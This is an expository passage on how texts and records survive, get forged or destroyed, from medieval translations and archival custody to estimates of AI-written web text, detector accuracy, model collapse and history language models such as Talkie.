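| *Mahavibhasha*, a vast work on Buddhist doctrine (complete text) | Sanskrit | Chinese, by Xuanzang |

A text in its author's language can look like the original and still be a translation back from another language. Burnett notes that the Arabic text of *On the Five Essences* in a collection of al-Kindi's writings published in Cairo in 1953 is a modern translation of Gerard's Latin. A much older case is *On Plants*, which Nicholas of Damascus based partly on a lost work by Aristotle. A medieval scholar translated the Greek version printed among Aristotle's works from Alfred of Shareshill's Latin, which Alfred had translated from Arabic. An editor who preferred the Greek version for its language would be choosing the one furthest from the original.

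Once people could read a work in their own language, they had less reason to keep copying it in another. Hunayn's Syriac versions were probably copied less as Arabic became the main language of medicine. Xuanzang built a pagoda to protect his Indian manuscripts, but nobody has found them, while his translations survive in many copies. But translation was hardly the main cause of such losses. As Buddhism declined in India, many of the libraries that might have kept the Sanskrit texts disappeared. Byzantine scribes kept copying Greek texts regardless of the translations made in Baghdad, which is why most of the Greek works Hunayn and his colleagues translated still exist in the original.

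Those Greek copies allowed later readers to correct a mistake that had begun in Baghdad. In the ninth century, translators around the philosopher al-Kindi adapted part of the *Elements of Theology* by Proclus, who lived some 750 years after Aristotle. The adaptation circulated under Aristotle's name, which Gerard kept in his Latin translation. European universities taught it as the *Book of Causes*. In 1268 William of Moerbeke translated Proclus's original directly from Greek. Thomas Aquinas compared the two books and, within about four years, worked out that the *Book of Causes* was drawn from Proclus.

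## Archives: custody, forgery and destruction

Aquinas could trace the *Book of Causes* because he had another book to compare it with. Most records of everyday business exist in only one or two copies. For centuries the English Exchequer, which collected the king's revenue, recorded payments as notches in a hazel stick. A clerk then split the stick lengthwise so that each party kept half. If either party added a notch later, the halves would no longer match.

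An archive keeps the records that an office, company or person made or received in the course of business, whereas a library mostly collects works written for others to read. An archive should also be able to show who has held its records since they were made or received, an unbroken account called the chain of custody.

Archives also arrange their holdings differently from libraries. Cook's *What is Past is Prologue* treats a Dutch manual of 1898 as the start of modern archival theory. The manual required archivists to keep each office's records separate and in the order the office had used. A note that reads only "Approved" is nearly worthless by itself, but in its original file it follows the proposal it refers to.

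### Jenkinson's case for unbroken custody

Hilary Jenkinson, who worked at the Public Record Office in London from 1906 to 1954, made the best-known argument for the chain of custody in his *Manual of Archive Administration* (1922). *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) quotes his definition of an archival document as one that formed part of a transaction and that the people responsible for the transaction, or their legitimate successors, then kept for their own information.

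Jenkinson thought such documents were impartial in the sense that they were not written to mislead historians. A clerk who recorded a payment to a carpenter wanted to keep the accounts straight, though he could still be mistaken or lying to his superiors. Jenkinson also thought the documents were likely to be authentic, because an office that depends on its records has good reason to prevent tampering.

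Eastwood (2004), in *Jenkinson's Writings on Some Enduring Archival Themes*, retells one of Jenkinson's examples, a court account book with an entry that helps to date a Shakespeare play. The entry would have been excellent evidence if the book had stayed where it belonged, but a Shakespeare enthusiast had had the book in his possession, and some people suspected him of writing the entry himself. The details fit the case of Peter Cunningham, a government clerk who tried to sell two such books to the British Museum in 1868. One of them lists a performance of "The Moor of Venis" in 1604. Most scholars now accept the books as genuine, after decades of argument and examinations of the ink and paper.

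### What custody cannot guarantee

The weak point in Jenkinson's argument is the custodian. An office may want accurate records for its own use and still want outsiders to see different ones. Cook mentions that people altered British records of the First World War to make Field Marshal Haig look less responsible for the slaughter on the Western Front.

British colonial files are a larger example. As colonies approached independence, the Colonial Office had to decide which papers to leave behind. The National Archives' *Foreign and Commonwealth Office and predecessors*, a catalogue entry, summarises a May 1961 telegram instructing officials not to hand over anything that "might embarrass Her Majesty's Government". *Destroying and Doctoring the Empire's Past* (Hurst, 2025) describes how officials burned files in India and Malaya and dumped others in Lake Victoria and the South China Sea. In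 some colonies they removed awkward papers from folders before passing the folders on.

They also shipped about 20,000 files to Britain, where the government denied for decades that it had them. It admitted having them in 2011, after elderly Kenyans who had been tortured during the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s took it to court. Banton, a former archivist at the National Archives, points out that such files can matter to people asserting their legal rights as well as to historians. The files had a good chain of custody because they had been in official hands the whole time. That shows no outsider tampered with them, but it doesn't show what officials had already removed.

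In Hong Kong, by contrast, Hurst found no evidence of mass destruction of files. Officials copied 27,000 files for London before the handover in 1997, and nearly all the originals went to the new government. But the British copies remain closed, and London has promised to consult Beijing before publishing any of them.

Archives also have to throw most things away. The records of the First World War alone were thought to be as bulky as everything the Public Record Office then held. Jenkinson preferred to let administrators discard what they no longer needed before the rest reached the archive. He expected archivists to choose what interested historians of their own day, and nobody can predict what later historians will need. Naval officers, for instance, recorded the weather in their logbooks to help run the ship, and climate researchers now use those entries.

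Cook objects that this would allow a president like Richard Nixon to destroy the evidence against himself. Theodore Schellenberg, Jenkinson's American rival, objected on more practical grounds. The US federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in its entire previous history, and he thought researchers would be lost unless archivists selected the valuable ones. He made selection part of his definition of an archive.

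Schellenberg was right that someone has to choose which records to keep, and Cook's objection is a good reason not to leave the choice to people the records might incriminate. Jenkinson's worry about prediction still stands. An archive can reduce the damage by listing what it destroyed and why, so that later readers don't assume nothing happened where records are missing. The colonial series at the National Archives includes some of these lists.

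### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

People forged documents long before there were professional archivists. The Donation of Constantine, a forgery probably written in the eighth century, purports to be a decree by the fourth-century emperor Constantine giving Pope Sylvester authority over Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Later popes used it to support their claims against kings and emperors.

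In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla wrote a treatise against the Donation of Constantine. He had no original, so he couldn't study the parchment, handwriting or seal. He first argued that no emperor would give away half his empire and that Constantine's sons and nobles would never have let him. This is his weakest argument, because rulers sometimes act unexpectedly.

Valla then looked for traces that such a transfer of power should have left. He found no ancient historian who described it, no official whom Sylvester had appointed to govern a province, and no coins from the pope's supposed reign. The German churchman Nicholas of Cusa had pointed out a few years earlier that the histories did not mention the transfer.

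Valla's most famous evidence was the language. The decree lists "satraps" among Constantine's officials, although satraps were Persian governors. It calls Constantinople the seat of a patriarch even though, in the story, the emperor had not yet founded the city. The Latin also has words and constructions that an educated secretary of Constantine's day would not have used. Forgers find such mistakes hard to avoid because people seldom notice which of their own words are recent.

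Valla was not neutral, since his employer, Alfonso of Aragon, was fighting for the kingdom of Naples against a rival whom the pope supported. But anyone who knew Latin could check his argument about satraps, regardless of who employed him. By about 1600 Cardinal Cesare Baronio, the leading Catholic historian, also regarded the document as a forgery.

### Mabillon's tests for charters

The systematic study of documents grew out of a quarrel between religious orders. In 1675 Daniel van Papenbroeck, a Jesuit, argued that many of the oldest charters in French monasteries were forgeries, and that the older a charter was supposed to be, the less anyone should trust it. This threatened the Benedictines, whose abbeys relied on such charters to prove their claims to lands and privileges. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine monk in Paris, replied in 1681 with *De re diplomatica*, which gave the field of diplomatics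 its name.

Mabillon's method was to collect charters from many archives, work out how the clerks of each period normally wrote them, and compare a doubtful charter with that pattern. He printed engravings of the handwriting so that readers could make the comparison themselves. For a document presented as an original charter of a seventh-century Frankish king, the tests look roughly like this:

| Feature | Normal for the period | Reason for suspicion |
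|---|---|---|
| Material | Papyrus, with parchment taking over from about the 670s | Parchment several decades too early |
| Handwriting | The cramped, joined script of royal clerks | Carolingian minuscule, which came later |
| Language | Irregular spelling and grammar | Polished Latin |
| Date | The year of the king's reign | The year since the birth of Christ |
| Seal | Wax fixed to the sheet | Wax hanging from a cord or strip |

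Bad Latin, which Valla had treated as a sign of forgery, counts in favour of a Frankish charter, because the king's clerks wrote that way. Mabillon also insisted on considering all of a document's features together, because one odd feature may have an innocent explanation. The scribe may have been unusual, or the document may be a later copy of a genuine charter, in later handwriting.

In 1703 another Jesuit, Barthélemy Germon, objected that the method was circular, because Mabillon knew what genuine charters looked like only from charters he had already assumed were genuine. The objection has some force, but forgers working in separate monasteries over several centuries are unlikely to have produced the same handwriting, spelling and formulas by accident. When charters from unconnected archives agree on such details, a much simpler explanation is that they all came from the royal writing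 office.

Papenbroeck graciously accepted Mabillon's method, though he had been right about how widespread forgery was. In his 2001 edition, the German historian Theo Kölzer judged about two-thirds of the surviving charters of the Merovingian kings, who ruled the Franks until 751, to be forgeries. Many of these had never left the abbey whose monks forged them, so they had an unbroken chain of custody that began with the forger. The monks wrote some to replace genuine charters they had lost and others to record grants they had invented.

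### Alexandria and the Maya books

Most historians now doubt that any one event destroyed the great library of Alexandria, though popular accounts describe a single fire. Julius Caesar's troops started a fire near the harbour in 48 BC that probably burned some books, but scholars worked in the city for centuries afterwards. Fighting around AD 272 wrecked much of the palace quarter. The story that Arab conquerors burned the books to heat the baths in the 640s first appears more than 500 years after the supposed event.

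In 2002 the papyrologist Roger Bagnall argued that historians had paid too much attention to the fires at the Library of Alexandria. He thought the ancient figures of several hundred thousand rolls were far too high, and that papyrus in a damp coastal city would not have lasted more than a few centuries. The library could have kept its books only by paying scribes in every generation to replace worn rolls. If the money stopped, the books would have been lost even without a fire. Nobody recorded this happening, though chroniclers are less likely to record gradual neglect than a fire, so the argument depends mostly on how long papyrus lasts.

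The loss of the Maya books is better documented. In July 1562, the Franciscan friar Diego de Landa held a public burning at Maní in Yucatán after learning that baptised Maya were still worshipping their old gods. He later wrote that he had found a large number of books, that he burned them all because they contained superstition and the devil's lies, and that this caused the Maya great distress. Only four Maya books are known today. Other missionaries also burned books and the climate destroyed more, so Landa was responsible for only part of the loss.

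Neglect gradually destroys records that nobody recopies. Someone like Landa seeks out every copy of a particular kind of book, so extra copies help only if they are out of reach. Three of the four surviving Maya books turned up in Europe, in Dresden, Madrid and Paris. All four deal with ritual, astronomy and the calendar. If the Maya also kept histories or accounts on paper, none have survived.

The fourth book reached a Mexican collector from looters in the 1960s, with no reliable account of where it had been. Scholars argued for about fifty years over whether it was a forgery. Dating the paper could not settle the question, because a forger might have painted on blank ancient sheets. Mexican researchers declared the book genuine in 2018 after testing its materials, including the pigments.

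### Dublin, 1922

The Irish Public Record Office lost its collection because it had gathered so much in one place. From the 1860s it moved records from damp and scattered offices into a new building at the Four Courts, a complex of law courts in Dublin. A law of the 1870s also required Church of Ireland parishes to send in their old registers unless they could store them safely.

In 1922, at the start of the Irish Civil War, opponents of the treaty with Britain occupied the complex and kept explosives there while government troops shelled it. The record office blew up at about 11.30 a.m. on June 30, according to The Irish Times' *Recovering history* (2022). Ernie O'Malley, one of the occupiers, saw sheets of paper floating against the smoke. The Irish Times' *Worldwide interest expected as 19th-century Irish census records recovered and put online* (2025) lists among the losses chancery records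 going back to the fourteenth century, royal land grants, wills, title deeds and parish registers. The registers that parishes had kept themselves survived.

Historians have been looking elsewhere for copies of the lost records. They know what to look for because Herbert Wood, an official at the record office, published a detailed guide to its contents in 1919. The Virtual Record Treasury of Ireland, a project based at Trinity College Dublin, went online in June 2022 with material from 70 archives, according to the Government of Ireland's *Archives around the world join forces to bring Ireland's destroyed Public Record* (2022). Trinity College Dublin's *Over half a million historical records now freely available* (2026) puts the total at 544,000 records and 340 million searchable words, from more than 100 archives and libraries. A year earlier there were 350,000 records.

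The replacements vary in quality. The English government papers on Ireland are originals, which survive in London because officials there kept their own files. For the years 1171 to 1307, the project has added 8,000 printed summaries of documents. A summary may preserve the names, date and subject of a grant, but an editor chose what to leave out, and nobody can use it to test the handwriting or seal.

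Only four volumes of the 1821 census returns survive, according to Irish Heritage News' *175,000 historical records released online on 103rd anniversary of Public Record Office* (2025). Genealogists had copied parts of this and later censuses into notebooks before the fire, and Kildare Local History's *Virtual Record Treasury* reports that the project has recovered more than 60,000 names from them. The four censuses from 1821 to 1851 counted about 29 million people in total, so this is roughly one name for every 490 people counted. The sample isn't random, because genealogists copied the families they or their clients were interested in. The notebooks can help show that a particular person lived in a particular house, but they are poor evidence of how many people in a county were servants.

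### The tobacco companies' own papers

In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The same year, an anonymous whistleblower sent internal papers from one of them, Brown & Williamson, to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The papers included a 1963 memo in which the company's lawyer wrote that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Another memo, from 1969, included the line "Doubt is our product" in a proposal for answering the evidence against smoking.

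Papers from an anonymous source have no chain of custody, so a company could ordinarily dismiss them as forgeries. Brown & Williamson went to court to get its leaked papers back, which made it difficult to claim they were forged. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, the courts sided with the university, whose library put the papers online.

Much more came out when US states sued to recover the cost of treating smokers. Settlements in 1998 required the companies to place the documents from these cases in public depositories and on websites. UCSF received an initial 40 million pages through the states' attorneys general. According to Glantz in *UCSF Makes Internal Firearm Industry Documents Public*, the collection began with about 10,000 pages and now holds 20 million documents. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the leading companies had misled the public for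 years about the dangers of smoking.

*INDRA* (Akselrad and Proctor, 2026), a paper about an AI tool for searching such collections, describes how the tobacco industry trained people to repeat its message. From 1975 to 1988, its lobbying group held 16 conferences called the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", usually at hotels in the Washington area. Hundreds of employees, wholesalers, lawyers and others learned to say that statistics could not prove smoking caused disease, and received diplomas.

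The litigation papers are trustworthy partly for Jenkinson's reasons. The companies wrote or received these memos, reports and customer letters in the course of business, and handed them over themselves. Once the papers were public, the companies no longer controlled the only copies. Researchers can also compare the files of several competing companies and their trade groups. Many of the statements were damaging to the people who made them, who had no obvious reason to invent them.

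Jenkinson's idea of impartiality fits the collection less well. Akselrad and Proctor call it an "adversarial archive" because courts forced the companies to disclose it, and some of the people who wrote the documents had expected this. Industry lawyers ran "caution in writing" seminars, and some memos may have been written for a future judge to read. A private admission that nicotine is addictive is therefore much stronger evidence than a private denial. The absence of a document is weaker evidence still, because the document may never have been written, a lawyer may have withheld it, or someone may have followed the instruction "please destroy", a phrase Akselrad and Proctor suggest searching for.

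## How much new writing still comes from people

The tobacco companies' lawyers hid or destroyed some records, but a person wrote every memo that survived. Nobody can assume that a person wrote a web page, a survey answer or a referee's report from 2026. Estimates of how much of this material involves AI range from 1% to more than 80%, depending mostly on where researchers look.

### AI text on the web

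Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived samples of the public web since 2008, and many language models learned from its text. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a 2026 study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues took 10,000 random English-language pages from each of the archive's 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026, or 490,000 in all. They ran the pages through Open Pangram, a free detector that scores text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted 0.2 or more as a sign of AI writing or substantial AI editing. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that threshold.

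Many of those pages are older than ChatGPT, which came out on November 30, 2022. The detector flagged 35% of pages with a later publication date. But Pew Research Center found a date in the code of only 10% to 15% of pages, and these aren't a random sample.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new pages. They drew monthly samples from the Internet Archive between August 2022 and May 2025, took the earliest archived copy of each page, and ran its longest paragraph through a commercial version of Pangram. By mid-2025, the detector classed about 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

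The two 35% figures agree less closely than they seem to, because Dolezal's covers pages that were new in 2025, while Pew's also includes pages from 2023, when AI text was less common. Either AI writing had become considerably more common by 2026 or the samples differ in some other way.

Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and most of 2022, when the web had very little AI text. Nearly all of these must be false positives, and Pew didn't subtract them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector on 5.1 million pages in all languages, and corrected for both false positives and missed AI text. It estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 had AI-generated or AI-edited text.

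| Domain | Flagged by Pew, 2021–22 | Flagged by Pew, 2026 | Estimate by Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.3% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Both studies find much less AI text on American university and government sites than on commercial ones. This helps auditors, who would often start with university and government sites. Pew's .gov figure for 2026 is based on about five flagged pages out of 669, so it could easily be off by half.

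The gap between the studies is harder to explain. Visokay and colleagues put the share for English-only pages at 33%, more than three times Pew's figure, and criticise Pew for reporting uncorrected flags. The standard correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of AI text caught − false-positive rate)

If the detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human ones and catches 72% of AI text, about its score on one English benchmark, the true share is 9/71, or 13%. This correction leaves most of the gap unexplained. Visokay's team also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive, and stripped menus and other boilerplate from the rest. These choices may have been right, since it matters little who wrote a login page. But their detector setting flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and even after correction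 their model puts the AI share at 4.9% for one group of sites in 2019, which is surely too high. For English pages as a whole, a fair estimate of the AI share seems to be between a tenth and a third.

### Why a detector works better on a thousand documents than on one

Some detectors measure how well a language model can predict a text. Models tend to choose likely words, so very predictable prose suggests a machine wrote it. Binoculars, a free detector of this kind, also accounts for how much two models' predictions differ, so that an odd topic alone doesn't make a text look human. The method can misclassify famous texts. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that its Binoculars-based system classed a website hosting the Bible as mostly machine-written, because the Bible appears so often in language models' training data that they can easily predict it.

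Other detectors, including Pangram, learn from labelled examples of human and AI writing. They can pick up patterns such as frequent use of "notably". *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that word 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text.

The best detectors of AI writing do well on ordinary prose of reasonable length. In 2026, Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before 2022 and about 500 words long. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them as AI-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, mostly fiction. All three caught nearly everything that AI models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models first read five passages by an author and then imitated the style, the detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the imitations overall, and about a quarter of those in scientific writing.

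The accuracy of AI-text detectors varies a lot with the tool and the text. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research brief from BFI at the University of Chicago, reports that an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, adds that even the commercial tools were less accurate on passages under 50 words, and many survey answers and forum comments are that short.

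A known error rate can correct an estimated share, but it can't identify which documents the detector got wrong. In 2026 Open Pangram flagged about 16 of the 1,571 .edu pages in Pew's sample. If it still makes false alarms at the 2021–22 rate, people wrote about eight of the flagged pages. Subtracting eight corrects the estimate, but anyone who accuses the author of a particular flagged page of using AI has a roughly even chance of being wrong.

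People still accuse writers of using AI. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI, and the organisers had not announced a conclusion when the paper appeared.

Pooling documents from the same source makes AI writing easier to detect, but it can't help with a lone letter or a one-page notice. He and Govindan's system missed about 15% of mostly AI-written websites when it had one page from each. With 15 pages, it missed 1.5% and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human sites. They estimate that at least 20.9% of the English-language sites Common Crawl archived in the first seven months of 2026 were mostly machine-written, up from 2.0% in late 2022.

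Detectors often miss human text that a model has rewritten. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, gave 1,800 human texts to four language models and tested detectors at settings that wrongly flag 1% of human writing. Binoculars caught 94% of text that the models wrote themselves and 83% after a model had rewritten its own text, but only 15% of human texts that a model had rewritten. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, fell from 91% to 31%. Lighter editing is even harder to detect. According to *SnapJudge* (2026), the detector that Pew used flagged 65% of heavily polished passages and 13% of lightly polished ones, so Pew's 10% probably misses much minor editing.

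Whether a rewritten human text should count as AI text depends on what it is used for. A clerk who has a chatbot tidy up the minutes of a meeting is still the source of what happened there, provided the chatbot leaves the facts alone. If a record contains a wrong number, it is a poor answer key whether a person or an AI wrote it. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tested whether 11 commercial "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors, preserve facts. Each tool changed or dropped a number, name or quotation in 35% to 65% of the documents that had one. Most of the changes were to wording in quotation marks, much of which was sample phrases rather than anyone's actual speech. Counting only numbers and names, the range was 11% to 58%. The study used only 20 documents per tool. A rule-based program compared the texts, and only AI systems, not people,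 checked the program's accuracy.

### Annotators, survey respondents and peer reviewers

Many answer keys come from people who label data online for small payments. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. Language models can easily do this kind of task, so the estimate is weak evidence about other work.

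The most direct evidence comes from Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, obtained the ChatGPT histories and Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. For 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, or 1%, they found chats that took place during the study and helped to answer it. They detected no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

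About 68% of these people had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, so a survey that asks who has ever done so will produce a much higher figure than a count of assisted submissions. 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Researchers paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions visibly prohibited AI. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed answers, which Prolific's AI detector doesn't check.

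The 1% may be too low because three-quarters of the participants also used other AI services more than once a month and Sehgal's team couldn't see those chats. On the other hand, people who use ChatGPT every week probably rely on it more than the average Prolific worker does.

The choice of platform matters more than either bias. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. By their criteria, under 10% of participants on Prolific used AI for a written answer, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. They couldn't be certain who had used AI, and each group had only about 50 people, but those problems can't account for a difference that large. They found no AI use in a Prolific group that they had asked not to use it. Blocking copy and paste on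 Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

AI answers can also hide disagreement. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on one platform admitted using AI to answer open-ended questions, and in which AI answers resembled one another more than human answers did. A council that asked residents what to do with a disused railway could mistake this similarity for consensus.

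Many teams now have a model propose labels and ask people to approve or correct them, which can make the annotators' judgments less independent. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested this practice with 410 annotators on subjective tasks. The suggestions didn't make annotators faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded a model against these labels, its F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms) was as much as 0.56 higher on some labels than when they graded it against labels made without suggestions. A dataset's description could still truthfully call the labels human-reviewed, because a person had approved each one.

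Peer reviews supply ground truth for tests of research judgment, and estimates of how much of their text comes from AI again depend on detectors. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In November 2025, Pangram ran its detector on about 75,800 reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and classed 21% as entirely AI-generated. Pangram sells the detector. AI researchers are also presumably quicker than most to use AI, so reviewers in history or medicine may behave quite differently. Still, using ICLR's 2026 scores to test whether a model can judge papers would partly mean comparing it with other models.

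### Wikipedia, Stack Overflow and wordfreq

Creston Brooks and colleagues at Princeton estimated that more than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 had substantial AI text, using detectors set to flag 1% of older articles. Many of the flagged articles promoted a person or business, or had few sources. Since August 2025, Wikipedia's administrators have been able to quickly delete articles that show clear signs of unreviewed AI writing. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, worries more about losing people. It reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen about 8% in a year, and warned that fewer visitors could mean fewer volunteers. The worry is reasonable, but a drop in page views doesn't show that fewer people are editing.

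The decline at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, is much clearer. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared it with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about a quarter relative to those sites. By December 2025 users were posting fewer than 4,000 questions a month, down from around 200,000 at the peak in 2014. The site had been shrinking before ChatGPT, and many programmers complained about its strict moderators, so AI isn't the only cause. But a programmer who asks a chatbot leaves no public question for others to answer, so there will be fewer human answers for checking the next generation of programming tools.

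Robyn Speer's wordfreq project estimates how often people use each word in about 40 languages, using sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news and social media. In September 2024 she announced that she would no longer update it, so its data stop at about 2021. She wrote that AI text had made the web useless for measuring how people use words, and gave the example of "delve", which ChatGPT used so much that it distorted the word's overall frequency. Twitter and Reddit had also restricted access to their conversations.

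Word frequencies depend on what people write, so Speer had nothing else to check the counts against. In Pew's samples of pages published since ChatGPT's release, the frequency of a set of words that AI models use especially often more than doubled between early 2023 and early 2026. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that people have started to use such words more themselves. Nobody can tell from the page counts alone how much of the increase comes from machines and how much from people who have picked up their vocabulary.

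### Model collapse and why evaluation has a separate problem

The best-known worry about AI text is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety in models that learn from the output of earlier models. Burden and colleagues give the example of a population in which 1% of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue. A random sample of 20 people has an 82% chance of including no red hats. A model that learned from a sample with no red hats would never mention them, and its output would make them rarer in the next sample.

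In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in each round, the models degraded much less.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't normally throw their old data away. The mathematics is simple if the model is just estimating a number. Suppose each round of data adds independent noise with variance σ². If every model learns only from its predecessor's output, the noise accumulates in full, and after *n* rounds the variance is *n*σ². If each new batch joins the earlier ones, batch *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so its noise shrinks by a factor of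 *i* and its variance by *i*². The total is then

σ²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < 1.65σ²

however many rounds there are. Their experiments with language models also found that keeping the original data prevented collapse.

The debate has since moved to less dramatic harms. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers were using eight different definitions of model collapse, and that the most severe predictions assumed unrealistic training methods. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that, in simple models, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the dataset grows. Dolezal and colleagues say it is still an open question whether collapse occurs only when a model learns from its own family's output, or also when the web contains text from many different models. Leading models have kept improving while AI text has spread, which is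 strong evidence against a general collapse. It is weaker evidence about rare facts and minority dialects, which models could lose without much effect on their scores on popular benchmarks.

Model-written answers would be a problem for evaluation even if they did no harm in training. A developer can filter billions of training examples or outweigh the bad ones with good ones, but an answer key is small, and each item directly raises or lowers a score. Suppose a model that is right 80% of the time wrote 24% of the answer key for a four-option test, and careful people wrote the other 76% without error. That model would score 100% on the items it answered for the key and 80% on the rest, or about 85% overall. A better model that is right 84% of the time, with errors independent of the first model's, would score only about 80%.

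Dolezal's team had 50 people check factual claims from the web pages in their samples and found no significant rise in false claims as the share of AI text grew, though with only 33 monthly samples they could have missed a modest increase. Even if AI pages are as accurate as human ones, an auditor who checks a chatbot's answer against a page that the same chatbot wrote learns nothing from the agreement. Collections fixed before 2022 mostly avoid this problem, but they can't settle questions about later events.

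## Dated collections and the models trained on them

In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website listing collections free of AI-generated text. He called it lowbackgroundsteel.ai but forgot to mention it on his blog for two years (*Low-background Steel*, 2025).

The name comes from physics. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosion in 1945 the air contained radioactive fallout. Electronic Design's *Why Pre-Nuclear Steel Matters for Ultra-Sensitive Radiation Detectors* explains that such traces hardly matter in routine measurements, but can swamp an experiment to detect an event that may happen once a year in a tonne of material. Physicists therefore sought steel from before 1945, some of it from sunken warships. Others had already compared this steel to text from before chatbots. *The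 New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (2025) cites one such comparison, posted by the artist and programmer Kyle McDonald on December 5, 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release.

The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because AI text doesn't decay as fallout does. Most nuclear tests moved underground after 1963, the fallout has been decaying since, and new steel is now clean enough for most instruments.

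Graham-Cumming's list includes a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, when very few editors were using language models. People hadn't written all of it, however, because a program called Rambot had generated about 30,000 articles on American towns from census tables in 2002. The list also includes the Arctic Code Vault, a copy of public software that GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, made on February 2, 2020. GitHub put 21 terabytes of code on 186 reels of film and stored them in a disused coal mine on Svalbard. The film would be hard to alter without anyone noticing, but it is also hard to search.

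Harvard's Institutional Books, released in 2025, is much easier to use. It contains the text of nearly a million public-domain volumes from the university's library, about 242 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Google began scanning the books in 2006, and the library can check a doubtful passage against the paper copy.

For all these collections, the useful date is when someone copied or printed the text, which is harder to fake than a date in a file. Burden and colleagues consider data collected before 2022 almost certain to be free of AI text.

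### Clean text that the models have already read

These collections are much less useful as unseen tests. Nearly every large language model has trained on Wikipedia and on public code from GitHub, and many have trained on old books. If a tester hides the end of a Wikipedia paragraph from 2022 and asks a current model to supply it, the model may reproduce it from its training data.

An auditor can still use the old copy as an answer key, with some care. It is excellent evidence of what Wikipedia stated in August 2022, but weaker evidence of whether the statement was true, because a model that learned from the article may share its mistakes.

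Developers can avoid this problem by choosing the training text instead of the test. If a model learns only from text written before a certain date, everything after that date is unseen, however famous it has since become. Researchers call such a model a history language model or vintage model.

### Talkie and its modern twin

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest history model they knew of in April 2026. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The researchers chose that cutoff because US copyright still covers most later works.

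Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The twin did better on standard tests, mainly knowledge tests. But many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models were close on language understanding and arithmetic. The researchers suspect that bad transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap, but they haven't measured how much each contributes.

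The researchers also tested the models on HumanEval, the set of programming problems that Baidu's base model could reproduce almost in full. Talkie can hardly have memorised the answers, since there were no digital computers in 1930. The researchers gave history models of several sizes a few Python functions as examples, then a new problem, which counted as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The history models did far worse than their modern counterparts, though they improved slowly with more training.

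Every correct answer was either a single line of code, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to one of the functions in the prompt. The best answer was a decoder for messages encoded by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The prompt included the encoding function, and Talkie copied it and changed a plus to a minus.

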